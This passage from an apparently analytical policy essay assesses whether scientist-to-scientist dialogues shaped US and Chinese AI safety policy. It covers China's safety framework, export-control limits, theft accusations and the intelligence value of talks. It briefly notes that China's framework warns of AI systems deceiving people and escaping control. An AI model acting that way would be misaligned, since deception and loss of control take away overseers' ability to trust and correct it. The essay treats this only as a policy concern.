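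The other half of the claim is now out of date, because the governments agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks and announced the incident channel four months later. The evidence fits a more modest version of the essay's argument, in which a small group of scientists kept talking through a bad period and had ideas ready when officials returned to talks.

### Whether expert talks changed what governments do

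The strongest case that these contacts had influence is in China, where scientists who had joined international discussions of catastrophic risk helped create CnAISDA. Without those contacts, China might still have created a safety body, but probably with a different purpose. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a later sign of influence. It warns about deception and loss of control and asks developers to check safety during training, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The framework's warning about deception closely resembles one of the red lines that scientists set in Beijing in 2024.

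The scientists' statement came before the framework but did not necessarily lead to it. The framework's drafters could have learned about the same dangers from published research, American companies' reports or the incidents of summer 2026. The framework is also guidance, and it gives no independent evaluator a right to enter a Chinese laboratory. Its effect on what Beijing says about these risks is therefore clearer than its effect on what Chinese companies have to do.

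An effect on Washington is harder to find. China Focus criticizes the lack of any channel for bringing the definitions in the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. The essay attributes this to a divide between the researchers who attend such dialogues and the security specialists who advise Congress. It suggests creating a liaison between the dialogues and each country's standards body, and hiring more participants into government. Its best example of such a move is Jade Leung, who went from AI governance research in Oxford to a senior post at Britain's institute, but that helped Britain rather than the US.

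Experts who attend these dialogues also tend to expect more from official talks than people who have negotiated with China do. In Kimmel's poll, the dialogue participants rated nearly every topic as more feasible than the former negotiators did. The negotiators may have become too pessimistic, but they have seen agreements fail. In 2015 Xi promised that China would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, a promise Kimmel describes as short-lived and unenforceable. In 2023 the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defense secretary during the dispute over a Chinese balloon, though the two countries had set up a phone line for such crises.

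### Legal limits, delay and intelligence

American law restricts some of this contact. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List, so sending it American technology covered by export rules generally requires a license. Researchers can usually still discuss published work with it, but a joint test involving unpublished software or methods could require a license, and many universities and companies would rather avoid the question. Singer and colleagues also mention proposed legislation to restrict AI research with China. Contact through standards bodies is legally safer because the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese ones there.

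Accusations of theft are another reason for caution. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. China called the charge groundless, according to the Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. An American laboratory that explained its testing methods to one of these companies would struggle to defend the decision in Washington.

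Some American policymakers also fear that Beijing uses talks to delay decisions. Kimmel considers this a reasonable concern and thinks either government might want to look responsible while conceding nothing. The harm depends on whether anyone postpones a measure during the talks. There is little sign of that so far, since the United States tightened its chip controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. Talks among scientists are even less likely to delay decisions, because scientists do not control government measures.

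Intelligence gathering is a stronger reason for caution, although some Americans see it as an advantage. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials value the talks for what they reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. China Focus similarly urges Washington to regard unofficial research exchanges as "intelligence, not concession". This argument may persuade Congress to tolerate the meetings, but Chinese security officials can read it too. If they see their scientists as sources for the United States, they may stop the scientists from attending or tell them what to say, and the Americans would then learn less about China's plans and accidents.
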